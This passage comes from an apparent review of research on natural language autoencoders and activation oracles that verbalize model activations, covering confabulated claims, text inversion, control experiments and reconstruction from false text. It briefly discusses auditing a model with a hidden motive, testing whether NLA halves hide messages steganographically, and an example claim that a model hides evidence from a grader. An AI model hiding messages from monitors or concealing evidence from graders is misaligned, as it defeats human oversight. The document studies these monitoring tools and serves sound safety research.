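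The researchers then taught the fantasy facts to the verbalizer, using 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. The table gives the average accuracy over the six attributes.

| Target knows the facts | Verbalizer knows the facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| No | Yes | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Accuracy was slightly higher when the target model had no information about these people. A faithful verbalizer should then have scored zero, because it had no information to report.

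The two lower rows are weaker evidence than they look. With ten possible answers, random guessing is right a tenth of the time, and Patchscopes makes a guess at every layer. A logistic probe trained on the target's activations scored only 0.18 to 0.38, so the attributes were hard to extract by any method. But a verbalizer that guesses from a learned list of answers is still using its own knowledge.

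Verbalizers don't always fail this way. Karvonen and colleagues report that their activation oracles recovered biographical facts that were finetuned into a target model and absent from the input. The oracles' training data was more varied than LIT's. Li and colleagues tested two methods on 8-billion-parameter models, and neither method was an NLA.

An NLA's verbalizer can also use its own knowledge, because it starts as a copy of the target model. In Anthropic's audit of a model with a hidden motive, the researchers initialized the verbalizer from the audited model, so the verbalizer's weights already contained implicit knowledge of the documents behind the motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbalizer that sees only one vector is less able to draw new inferences than a model that reads the whole context, but they concede that the verbalizer could in principle describe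 things the activation does not encode.

Removing the activation can expose this problem. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an April 2026 post by Arya Jakkli and colleagues, describes a test on topics that Chinese models censor. An oracle built from Qwen3 answered questions about Falun Gong and the Tiananmen Square killings while the target model gave censored responses. The oracle revealed the censored information more readily when it received no activations. The researchers suggest that finetuning had partly undone the oracle's own censorship. They used only three prompts, but the result shows that the oracle's answers need not have come from the target's activations.

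### Text inversion

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of this study, uses the term "text inversion" for answers that paraphrase the words near an activation without describing anything deeper in the model's state. Much of an oracle's training gives it practice at this, because the task is to predict the text before or after a token.

To detect text inversion, researchers can give a language model only the nearby text and see whether it can answer the same question. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle why a reasoning model was about to abandon a line of thought. About 10% of the oracle's answers were both correct and specific. After they removed the cases a language model could answer correctly from the preceding text, about 5% remained.

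A second test keeps the nearby words the same and changes what came before them. Jakkli and colleagues wrote pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact. In one pair, the complete problem gave a swimming pool's length and width, while the other gave only the floor area. They found neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the model's reasoning about both problems. The oracle gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact. The test couldn't rule out that the oracle failed because the activations at those phrases didn't contain the difference.

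Researchers can also sort correct answers by whether the answer word appears nearby. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), an oracle read the activations of a model reasoning about whether to walk or drive. The oracle answered "walk" for only two of the eight five-token spans containing that word, but for 64 of the 102 spans without it, and copying from the span can't explain those 64 answers. But the wider context did affect the answers. When "walk" but not "drive" appeared within 25 tokens on either side, the oracle answered "walk" in 12 of 13 cases.

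*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* avoids source text by adding and subtracting the activations of single words. In the familiar analogy, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should give something close to "queen". NLA explanations of the combined vectors often contained the target word, even when explanations of the third input word alone never did. At some later positions in the prompt, this worked only for the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B. The controls show that a verbalizer can read something from a vector that it could not have copied from the input, but they give little evidence of how often it does so on ordinary text.

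The 500-token limit keeps Anthropic's NLAs from copying their whole input, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that explanations sometimes quote sentences from the context. They acknowledge that stronger optimization could make this more common, but suggest that describing the model's internal processing may help reconstruction more than quoting does when space is limited.

Limiting an explanation's length doesn't show that it contains anything beyond the input text. A judge may need only one phrase from a conversation to identify the user's occupation, and a 400-token summary of a long passage can answer most questions about it without quoting anything.

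### Vague answers

Jakkli and colleagues also questioned an oracle at 77 points in reasoning transcripts on 33 mathematics, physics and logic problems. One question was whether the model was uncertain and, if so, about what. A judge classified 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic.

A vague answer is hard to refute because it fits almost anything the model might be doing. "The model is working through a calculation" would be correct for nearly every arithmetic problem, whichever activation the oracle received. If a statement is true of 95% of inputs, learning that it is true provides only $\log_2(1/0.95) \approx 0.07$ bits of information. A statement true of 1% of inputs provides 6.6 bits, but an oracle that is guessing will usually get it wrong, so a score that counts only false claims rewards vague statements.

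The mismatched control helps here because a generic answer scores just as well with the wrong activation, so it adds nothing to the gap between matched and mismatched scores. Asking for more detail helps less, because the oracles confidently made things up when pushed to be specific. For a problem about arranging plates in a circle, one oracle described arrangements of letters, which was roughly relevant, but then mentioned the letters of BANANA, which were unrelated to the problem.

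One positive result came from steering a model slightly towards talking like a pirate. The oracle detected the change before a language model could detect it in the output. The researchers also say they may have evaluated the oracles wrongly or used them for the wrong tasks. *Building Better Activation Oracles*, a follow-up by Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), tried to reduce vagueness and hallucination with better conversational data, transcripts generated by the target model itself, activations from more layers and a new injection formula. It describes the capability gains as "marginal", although the oracles became substantially easier to use.

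### Predicting behaviour on altered inputs

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether activation-based explanations help someone who already has the full transcript. They judged an explanation by whether it helps a reader predict how the target model would behave if the prompt were different. Three of the four researchers also co-wrote Anthropic's NLA paper.

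One of their cases concerns a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. Gemma-3-27B gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, so the original names had apparently caused the mistake.

An automated pipeline called CHIVE found many such cases. It took prompts mostly from real user conversations, sampled 30 responses to each, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for unexpected behaviour. Opus then edited the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. The researchers used these experiments to write claims that a given edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The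 labels therefore depend on the target's measured behaviour, not on Opus's theory of the cause.

In one condition, a second model estimated the probability that a claim was true from the transcript alone. In the other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to an interpretability tool. Each NLA call returned explanations for up to 32 token positions. The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. The score is the chance that a true claim gets a higher probability than a false one.

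| Evidence | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved the predictions, and NLA explanations made Gemini's considerably worse. The tools also didn't help when Qwen3-8B was the target. More tool calls, more token positions and an overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to optimize the prompts didn't help either.

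The NLA explanations usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they carried some information. Adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised the score by 0.001, which suggests that nearly all of this information was already in the transcript.

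Individual explanations sometimes helped. Gemma had wrongly described a piece of decompiled code, `*&a5`, as a trick to prevent compiler optimization. The NLA explanations repeated that phrase without mentioning decompilers, and the predictor correctly concluded that Gemma had memorized the association and would make the same mistake without the surrounding code. But in another case, Gemma filled in a Twitch channel name, "xqc", by copying a default value from an unrelated tool. The explanations mentioned famous streamers, and the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would not affect Gemma's answer.

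Karvonen and colleagues also applied a kind of no-explanation control to four case studies in the NLA paper, including the English prompts that received Russian replies. They described each behaviour without its cause and asked Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 for five hypotheses. In every case, each model included the published cause among its first three hypotheses in at least six of ten attempts. They wrote the descriptions after the causes were known, which may have made guessing easier, but the result still weakens the case studies as evidence that an NLA is needed to think of such causes.

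The benchmark covers only causes that someone can test by editing a prompt, and nobody knows how far above 0.81 a perfect predictor could score. In models with planted secrets, however, a tool can reveal a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. An explanation that is redundant for prediction may also still correctly describe which parts of the prompt the activation encodes.

### Choosing a control for the claim

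Comparing checkpoints of one NLA requires the fewest controls. If the passages, questions and judge stay the same, the judge's guesses and background knowledge should affect the early and late scores about equally. A mismatched run at each checkpoint would show whether the later explanations had become easier to fit to any passage. If the matched score rose from 80% to 90% while the mismatched score rose from 50% to 55%, up to half of the gain might be unrelated to the particular activation.

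Higher scores for later explanations would show that readers learn more about the input from them, but not whether the improvement came from more copying. To find out, researchers would need to check separately whether scores also rose on questions whose answers do not appear in the input text.

An auditor who already has the transcript needs to compare the transcript alone with the transcript plus the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues made this comparison with finished NLAs, so we can't tell from their result whether the amount the explanations added rose or fell during training.

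The most convincing control for a claim about information in the target model is to keep the text fixed and change the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* did this with models finetuned to hide different words. The prompts were identical and contained none of the words, and the verbalizers had been trained only on the original models. Explanations contained the hidden word of the model being explained at 12% to 25% of positions, and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Neither text inversion nor the verbalizer's general knowledge can account for that difference.

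## False claims and writing quality over training

An explanation can lead a reader to the right answer and still be mostly wrong. A question about a user's occupation tests only the words about the occupation, so nobody may notice that the explanation also contains a made-up name, city and quotation. To count such errors, researchers check each claim against the target model's input text. Four groups have tracked the results over training, and they disagree on whether the claims become more accurate, less accurate or neither.

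### Checking an explanation claim by claim

A judge first splits the explanation into atomic claims, each of which can be right or wrong on its own. It then compares each claim with the source text up to the token that supplied the activation. In Lek and colleagues' version, a claim is supported if the source states or entails it, contradicted if the source contains evidence against it, and unsupported if the source does neither. The judge must quote evidence for the first two labels. It doesn't assess predictions about later text or claims about the model's hidden computation, because the source can't confirm or refute them.

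The half-written couplet about the rabbit is a convenient example because its source is so short. Opus 4.6 had read only "A rhyming couplet: He saw a carrot and had to grab it," when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the activation at the line break that follows. Here are seven claims from the explanation, with the labels they would get under these rules:

| Claim in the explanation | Label |
|---|---|
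| The text is a poem | Supported |
| Someone in it grabs a carrot | Supported |
| It has the header "Foolish poetry!" | Unsupported |
| It includes the request "Can you fix this poem?" | Unsupported |
| One line reads "He saw the carrot and quickly grabbed it" | Contradicted |
| The last word before the line break is "rabbit" | Contradicted |
| The next line will reveal a rabbit | Not assessed |

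Four of the six assessed claims fail, so the false-claim rate, which Lek and colleagues call the assertion risk, is 67%. The rate depends on how the judge treats claims that the source doesn't address. Skipping them would leave four claims and a rate of 50%. Keeping all six claims but counting only contradictions as false would give 33%.

Assertion risk gives a wrong surname the same weight as a long invented quotation. A second measure, token coverage, is the share of the explanation's tokens that belong to unsupported or contradicted claims, so it gives the quotation more weight than the surname.

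### Anthropic's results for the Claude NLAs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their verbalizers made false claims about the source at a "substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat through training. They had some reason to expect the rate to fall, because deleting true claims from an explanation damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones. They take the flat rate as a sign that reinforcement learning probably doesn't directly encourage confabulation.

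Writing quality declined steadily, which matched the researchers' impression of later checkpoints. They weren't surprised, since nothing in the reward favours good writing. The couplet explanation, for example, quotes the line about the carrot in several different versions, none of them correct. Some of the decline may come from the particular reward and not from reconstruction training in general, because removing its logarithm led to better writing at the same FVE.

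To see which kinds of claims were false, they ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary documents and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the verifiable claims, grade them and sort them by specificity. Claims about a theme, such as that the content concerns Joseon historical records, were more reliable than claims that name an entity, such as a historical figure called Jungjong, or claims about details, such as alleged quotations. The paper presents the rates in a chart, and Zhang and Turner's *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives them as 64% for themes, 28% for entities and 24% for details.

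Most of the false claims were at least related to the source text. For example, one explanation included the false claim that a text about Korean historical records mentions the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". This is the Korean title of the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty, a real work on the same subject.

Claims about themes have support more often than claims about details, so the overall false-claim rate can rise because explanations have become more specific. Suppose an early explanation makes five claims about themes, three about entities and two about details. With the rates above, we'd expect 45% of them to have support. If a later explanation makes two claims about themes, three about entities and five about details, we'd expect only 33% to have support, even though the verbalizer is as reliable on each kind of claim as before. A flat rate could also hide improvement on every kind of claim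 if explanations were becoming more specific.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier explanations repeated a claim made at the final token. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. This makes sense if the verbalizer reads true content from each activation but fills gaps with a fresh guess each time. Suppose that 30% of detailed claims are true, that a true one has a 50% chance of reappearing at a given neighbouring token, and that a false one has a 10% chance. A claim that does reappear there is then true with probability

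$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.5}{0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.68$$

In practice, the researchers give a specific claim more weight when several explanations repeat it. But repeated claims may be true more often partly because broad claims are both easier to repeat and more often true. Checking for recurrence also can't reveal a mistake that the verbalizer makes every time. If it associates Korean purges with one famous king, his name may appear in the explanations for all ten tokens whether or not the passage is about him.

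### Three judges with different access

Lek and colleagues wanted to measure usefulness, source support and writing separately. They use the same language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as the judge for all three, but give it different material each time:

- The utility judge receives the explanation and a question with a list of possible answers, but not the source.
- The source-support judge receives the source and the explanation, and labels the claims.
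- The writing judge receives only the explanation. It counts defects in clarity, coherence and economy, such as unfinished sentences, conflicting statements and needless repetition, and must quote the exact words at fault.

In one of their sources, Jonn Hart is a stage name and the man's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA explanation gives his "actual full name" as Kristopher Ellis, then a "real last name" of Scott Gellell, then another full name, Tracy Ellzell. The source-support judge marks the names as contradicted. The writing judge can't detect that they are wrong, but it flags a coherence defect because one person can't have all three.

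The utility questions cover 12 classification tasks, ranging from topic and sentiment to verb tense and whether an exact name appears. In another task, the judge picks the true 32-token continuation of a document from ten candidates. In the last, the judge predicts whether the target model answers a user, refuses or asks for clarification.

#### Hard negatives

A judge could answer many of these questions from the topic alone. To find out whether explanations contain more than that, Lek and colleagues pair each source with a similar one that has a different answer to the same question. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" use the same words, but the answers to "Who lent the book?" differ. The hard-negative separation compares the probability that the judge gives to the correct answer $y$ after reading the source's own explanation with the probability it gives after reading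 the explanation of the similar source:

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid z_{\text{matched}})}{p(y \mid z_{\text{hard}})}$$

Suppose the judge gives "Alice" a probability of 0.8 after reading the explanation of the first sentence and 0.2 after reading the explanation of the second. The separation is $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ nats. If both explanations mention only that somebody lent a book, the judge has to guess each time and the separation is 0.

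Across 658 pairs, the separation rose from 0.6–1.1 nats after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 nats within the first few hundred updates, depending on the target model. The explanations had therefore become more informative about the particular source and not just its subject.

This total is the sum of a gain from the matched explanation and a penalty from the wrong one. Without an explanation the judge is at chance, so in the example the matched explanation raises the probability of "Alice" from 0.5 to 0.8, a gain of 0.47 nats, and the wrong explanation lowers it to 0.2, a penalty of 0.92 nats. In the experiment, the gain rose from 0.19–0.29 nats to 0.31–0.49, and the penalty rose from 0.44–0.83 to 0.91–1.86. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, which might suggest that explanations had mainly become more misleading when applied to the wrong source.

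But the calculation favours the penalty, because the gain can't exceed $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats and the penalty has no limit. The two sources in a pair also serve as each other's hard negatives. If the judge becomes more confident that Bob is the lender in the second sentence, which is correct, it must give "Alice" less probability there, and the penalty for the first sentence grows. The gain is easier to interpret by itself. It means the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct answer rose from about 0.60–0.67 to 0.68–0.82. Both the gain and the penalty levelled off after about 200 of the 1,600 updates.

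#### Rising false claims and writing defects

While the explanations became more useful, assertion risk and writing defects both increased in all three of the target models that Lek and colleagues trained on. They combine the two in an index, where $R$ is the assertion risk, $D$ is the number of defects per explanation, and time 0 is the end of the warm start:

$$I(t) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{R(t)}{R(0)} + \frac{D(t)}{D(0)}\right]$$

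The correlation between this index and FVE was 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B.

These correlations probably reflect writing defects more than false claims. Late in training, defects had roughly doubled, rising by 0.71 to 1.00 per explanation to about 1.4 to 1.6. Assertion risk had risen by at most 11 points from an already high level. If the risk goes from 70% to 80% and defects go from 0.6 to 1.4, the index rises by 0.74, and defects account for about nine-tenths of that. Any two quantities that rise steadily through training will also correlate, so the figures can't show that better reconstruction causes the false claims. Lek and colleagues leave open whether better reconstruction has to come with false claims.

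They also scored four NLAs that Anthropic had released. Assertion risk was 92.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, 83.1% for Gemma-3-12B, 76.3% for Gemma-3-27B and 76.4% for Llama-3.3-70B, and false or unsupported claims made up more than half of the explanation tokens for all four. The utility judge used these NLAs' explanations to pick the right continuation at least 96.6% of the time and to answer 79% to 86% of the classification questions correctly.

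### Changing the reward

Flow-NLA reduced these problems. It rewards explanations for helping to denoise an activation instead of for predicting it outright. Each table cell gives the standard NLA's result first and Flow-NLA's second. Utility is the average score on the three kinds of task.

| Target model | Utility (%) | Assertion risk (%) | Token coverage (%) | Writing defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
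| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.1, 83.3 | 83.7, 71.9 | 68.3, 54.7 | 1.63, 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 87.6, 88.3 | 77.8, 60.8 | 44.2, 33.8 | 1.38, 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 82.4, 81.1 | 81.3, 72.8 | 41.5, 38.9 | 1.50, 0.75 |

Over the second half of training, Flow-NLA's assertion risk and token coverage stayed close to or below their levels after the warm start. Writing defects grew, but only by 0.23 to 0.32 per explanation. Utility hardly changed, so vaguer explanations alone can't explain these results, although Flow-NLA's hard-negative penalty was slightly lower for Qwen and Gemma.

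Even so, 61% to 73% of the claims lacked support. It also isn't clear why the new reward helps, because it never uses the source text. Besides the reward formula, Lek and colleagues changed the reconstructor's warm start and took the scores from a running average of recent reconstructors. They caution that differences in how they ran the models also limit what they can attribute to the objective.

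Other developers have rewarded accuracy directly. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a preliminary LessWrong post, reports that about 90% of the specific claims in a Qwen3.6-27B NLA's explanations had no support in the input. Its developer then added a reward for the share of names, numbers and similar specifics in an explanation that also occur in the source. After 800 more steps, that share had risen from 12% to 42%, while FVE went from 0.413 to 0.419. Language-model judges preferred the new explanations in 84% of comparisons. They had preferred explanations from ordinary reinforcement learning to those from the warm start in only 55%, within the margin of error of an even split.

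The reward is crude because it checks only for matching strings. The explanation "Jake is dead" gets full credit for the name even if Jake is alive in the source, and a verbalizer can raise its score by naming fewer things. But the result suggests that an NLA can drop many of its false specifics without losing reconstruction accuracy, at least at this fairly low FVE.

The accuracy reward that Bazzani and Mossing tested can grade claims that Lek and colleagues leave out, because its judge checks statements about the text against the source and predictions against four sampled continuations. But rewarding accuracy throughout training made explanations vague, as in the example of the Korean-language event.

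### Why the studies disagree

The four studies that report a trend used different models, judges and rules.

| | Target models | Length limit (tokens) | Judge | Claims that the source doesn't settle | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Three Claude models | About 500 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not extracted | False claims roughly flat |
| Zhang and Turner | Qwen2.5-7B | 150 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Skipped | Support falls from 21% to 7.6% |
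| Lek and colleagues | Three open models, 7–12 billion parameters | 150 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Unsupported, except predictions and hidden computation | False and unsupported claims rise |
| Bazzani and Mossing | Qwen3-8B | 150 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Excluded | Accuracy improves early |

For the last entry, Bazzani and Mossing report that all their evaluations, including claim accuracy, improved in the first 100 iterations, but they don't mention claim accuracy when discussing later training.

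Model size is a plausible reason for the flat rate in the Claude NLAs. When Lek and colleagues scored the released NLAs with one judge and one set of rules, those for the two largest models had the lowest assertion risk. However, the NLA for the 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the one for the 27-billion-parameter model, and the models came from different families. The NLAs had also finished training, so their scores can't show whether false claims increase more slowly during training when the target model is large. None of the four studies tracked an NLA for a large open model through training.

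Differences in the judge and length limit can't explain every disagreement. Zhang and Turner, like Bazzani and Mossing, used Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, a 150-token limit and a small Qwen model, yet one pair found falling accuracy and the other an early improvement. Both could be right if accuracy rises at first and falls later. Their training and test data also differed. Zhang and Turner trained on 20,000 documents and tested on web text, while Bazzani and Mossing used 100,000 documents for the warm start alone, and a third of their test texts were chats.

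Studies could disagree about identical explanations because their labelling rules differ. Suppose an early explanation has four supported claims, three contradicted and three unsupported, and a later one has three supported, three contradicted and four unsupported. The share of contradicted claims stays at 30%, but the combined share of contradicted and unsupported claims rises from 60% to 70%. Zhang and Turner tell their judge to give nonsensical claims a score of 0, so a decline in writing quality directly lowers their measure of support. None of the studies reports grading one set of explanations under two sets of rules, which would be an inexpensive way to find out how much the rules affect the results.

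Training data, or something that varies with it, makes some difference to assertion risk. For Qwen2.5-7B, the risk was 92.6% with the NLA that Anthropic released and 83.7% with the one that Lek and colleagues trained. Anthropic used chats for half of the reinforcement learning data, while Lek and colleagues used only web text and had a different model from Anthropic's write the warm-start summaries. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

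The effect of explanation length remains untested. The Claude NLAs can write three times as many words, which could add safe general statements or more invented detail. Source length may matter too. A single sentence, like the one about Jonn Hart, can support only a few distinct claims, so a verbalizer that writes 150 tokens about it will probably have to invent some. Lek and colleagues measured false-claim rates on the sources for the classification tasks, whereas Anthropic used ordinary documents.

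The amount of training could also contribute. Zhang and Turner report an FVE of 0.61 for the Opus 4.6 NLA and 0.70 for their own. Lek and colleagues reached about 0.75. If false claims accumulate as reconstruction improves, the Opus 4.6 NLA may not have been trained enough for the increase to appear. But we would also expect this gap in FVE if larger models' activations are harder to reconstruct.

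In experiments, changing the reward or the warm start affected how claims changed over training. False claims grew less under Flow-NLA, which changes the reward. When Zhang and Turner warm-started an NLA on deliberately false summaries, support for its claims rose slightly during training instead of falling, but finished below 1%.

### More informative and less truthful at once

The false-claim rate, which is the share of claims that are wrong, can rise even as a reader answers more questions correctly from the explanations, because the reader benefits from whatever true information they contain. Suppose an early explanation of the Jonn Hart text makes eight claims, of which two are right: that the text is biographical and that it concerns a performer. A later explanation makes 15 claims, repeating the two correct ones and adding a third, that the text contrasts a stage name with a real name.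 The share of false claims rises from 75% to 80%, but the reader can answer one more question.

False claims can be informative too. "Gellell" and "Ellzell" are both wrong, but they share an ending with "Grizzell". That resemblance could help someone match the explanation to one of two biographies, though it would mislead someone who wanted to know the man's name. Multiple-choice tests are more like the matching task, which helps explain how a judge can pick the right continuation 97% of the time from text whose claims are mostly unsupported.

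Training does little to correct this because the reward compares each explanation with a single activation and never with a rival description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tests one released NLA by using the reconstructor to choose which of two texts fits an activation better. The correct explanation beat one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. It beat a fluent copy of itself, with one claim changed to something absent from the conversation, only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), barely better than chance. The test treats the original explanation as true, although it may already contain false claims, so it measures how much one additional error affects the reconstructor's choice. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also argues that recreating an activation from a text doesn't prove that the text explains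 it.

### When an unsupported claim may be true of the model

The claim that the carrot line ends in "rabbit" is false, since the word appears nowhere in the source. But Opus 4.6 was apparently planning to rhyme with it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model with the "mouse" edit, the rhyme changed about half the time. A source check would count the claim against the NLA, although "rabbit" is the most useful word in the explanation. The explanation seems to reflect a real plan but wrongly describes it as text already written.

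*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* distinguishes three things an explanation might be true about: the input, what the activation encodes, and the model's whole computation, including its intentions. Checking claims against the source text settles only whether they are true about the input. Other interpretability methods offer some evidence about what the activation encodes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE features generally agreed with NLA explanations, even though many specific claims about the text were wrong. This agreement is hard to measure precisely, because the claims are often narrower than the features. For example, a feature for Korean history would fit a true claim about the Joseon court and a false one equally well.

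Not every unsupported claim reveals something about the model. Opus 4.6 probably wasn't representing a header that read "Foolish poetry!", and nothing suggests that Qwen mistook Jonn Hart for Tracy Ellzell. Researchers need evidence from outside the source, such as the result of an intervention, to distinguish such inventions from real content.

We also can't apply the false-claim rates to statements about a model's beliefs or plans, which is why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit their results to claims about the input. For example, the claim that a model is hiding evidence from a grader contains both a theme (deception) and a detail (the grader). An auditor has no basis for giving it the 64% reliability of themes, the 24% reliability of details, or any figure in between.

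## How false text can still reconstruct an activation

Most specific claims in NLA explanations lack support in the source text, yet the reconstructor approximates the activation well from these explanations. It may rely on the few correct details, or the false claims may help too. Researchers have investigated this by altering explanations and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets, and by training NLAs on false text from the start.

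### Rewriting explanations while keeping their meaning

The two halves of an NLA might have developed a hidden code. If "moreover" had come to signal legal text, for instance, the reconstructor could recover information that no human reader would notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the bullet points of explanations, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. A code that depends on exact wording or on the order of the points shouldn't survive these changes. FVE dropped only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. The researchers conclude that there is little evidence of steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking text.

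Two other rewrites lowered FVE substantially, possibly by more towards the end of training. One removed contradictory claims to make explanations coherent, and the other compressed explanations to two or three sentences. The researchers point out that both rewrites remove information, so a drop in FVE is not clear evidence of a code. But when claims contradict each other, at least one is false, so part of the drop may come from removing false claims that helped reconstruct the activation. For example, the wrong versions of the carrot line in the couplet explanation all correctly mention someone grabbing a carrot.

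Paraphrasing also can't detect a code based on meaning. The hypothetical NLA that swaps "Tudor England" and "Joseon Korea" would pass the French test because the translation would keep the swap.

Dingeto made similar changes to explanations from the NLA that Anthropic's researchers released for Qwen2.5-7B. He scored them with his rescaled cosine.

| Change to the explanation | Score | Share of original score |
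|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Mask function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
| Shuffle all the words | 0.32 | 37% |
| Mask content words | 0.04 | 4% |

The reconstructor needs the content words but also works with synonyms for them, so it appears to respond mainly to meaning. But it doesn't work well on all English text. When Dingeto gave it the source passage in place of the explanation, the score was only 0.27, even though the passage can't be wrong about its own content. He attributes part of this gap, but not most of it, to the reconstructor's specialization in text written like an explanation. Specialization may matter more than he thinks, since Bazzani and Mossing's reconstructor did well with short extracts of source text after training on them. They used a different model and a different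 score, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Deleting one claim at a time

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting those related to the passage hurt more than deleting unrelated ones. For example, the false reference to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" could still point the reconstructor towards Korean history.

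Both trends were noisy, and the researchers describe the reconstructor as "only a weak per-claim verifier". If deleting a sentence doesn't change the error, an auditor can't conclude that the sentence was false. Repetition may be one reason. If an explanation correctly mentions Korean history in three places, deleting one mention removes almost no information. Deletion can also leave a fragment unlike anything in the reconstructor's training data, which could increase the error whether or not the deleted sentence was true.

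### The Carthage experiments

Zhang and Turner trained several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code, varying only the Claude-written summaries that the NLAs learned from in the warm start.

In the first variation, every summary ended with the Roman senator Cato the Elder's line that Carthage must be destroyed. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added this sentence to its explanations. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of 780 iterations.

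In the second, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the content of each summary, which made the references harder to cut. One summary compared the momentum of an unfinished list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". After 100 iterations, 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200, 0.6% did. At the end, the name appeared in two of 1,000 explanations, one of them about Carthage College, and neither expressed any affection.

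Zhang and Turner chose Carthage because Qwen almost certainly has no opinion about destroying it. If the sentence had survived, Claude's summaries could have made the target model seem to hold a conviction it doesn't have. They attribute the sentence's disappearance to the 150-token limit, since a sentence repeated in every explanation uses up tokens without helping to reconstruct any particular activation.

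The result suggests that reinforcement learning can remove fixed biases in the warm start. But it removed the sentence for being uninformative rather than untrue, so a bias that varies with the text might survive. For example, if Claude described every formal letter as hostile, the word "hostile" would help the reconstructor recognize formal letters.

### Starting from false summaries

The third variation tested this possibility. Zhang and Turner told Claude to identify the two or three features most useful for predicting the next token, and then to write related statements that were entirely false. One passage advertised a workshop on arpilleras, Latin American textile pictures, and broke off after the words "flour or wheat". Claude wrote that arpilleras originated in 14th-century Portugal and invented a list of four required materials, but it correctly gave "wheat" as the last word. Claude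 quoted the ending correctly in almost all of its false summaries.

The researchers trained an NLA on these summaries and had Claude Opus 4.8 grade its claims on 1,000 unseen passages.

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims supported after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims supported at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

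Reinforcement learning nearly eliminated the difference in reconstruction, although 99.3% of the second NLA's claims were still unsupported. The reward therefore allows at least two very different ways of writing about the same activations. Each NLA seems to have stayed fairly close to the style it started with, probably in part because of the KL penalty.

The text is more useful than the 99.3% figure suggests. One test passage gives instructions for a gym routine and breaks off at "a manual exer". The normal NLA described it as marketing for rehabilitation exercise, and the other NLA as a book about designing exercise programmes. Both invented quotations, but both correctly gave "exer" as the unfinished final word. A reader could tell from either explanation that the passage concerns exercise and that the word is probably "exercise". The judge graded only one or two claims per sentence,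 so a correct fragment inside a false sentence may have earned little credit.

### How much depends on the last token

The warm-start prompt asks Claude to end each summary with a description of the last token. *Some observations about NLA explanations*, a LessWrong post, tested how much this paragraph matters in NLAs for open models. Removing the first two of three paragraphs did little harm to reconstruction, while removing the last one did far more.

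Zhang and Turner found similar evidence in a quick experiment. They trained an NLA on only the final paragraph of each of Claude's summaries, and it reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 iterations. The rest of a normal explanation therefore added about 0.03, or possibly nothing if the two runs differed by chance.

This fits Bazzani and Mossing's success in reconstructing activations from the last twelve tokens of the source text. The target model uses the activation to predict the next token, which usually depends heavily on the most recent words. A verbalizer that describes the last word correctly can therefore get most of the score even if the people, places and quotations in the rest of its text are made up. An auditor with the transcript can already read the last word, so describing it helps them least.

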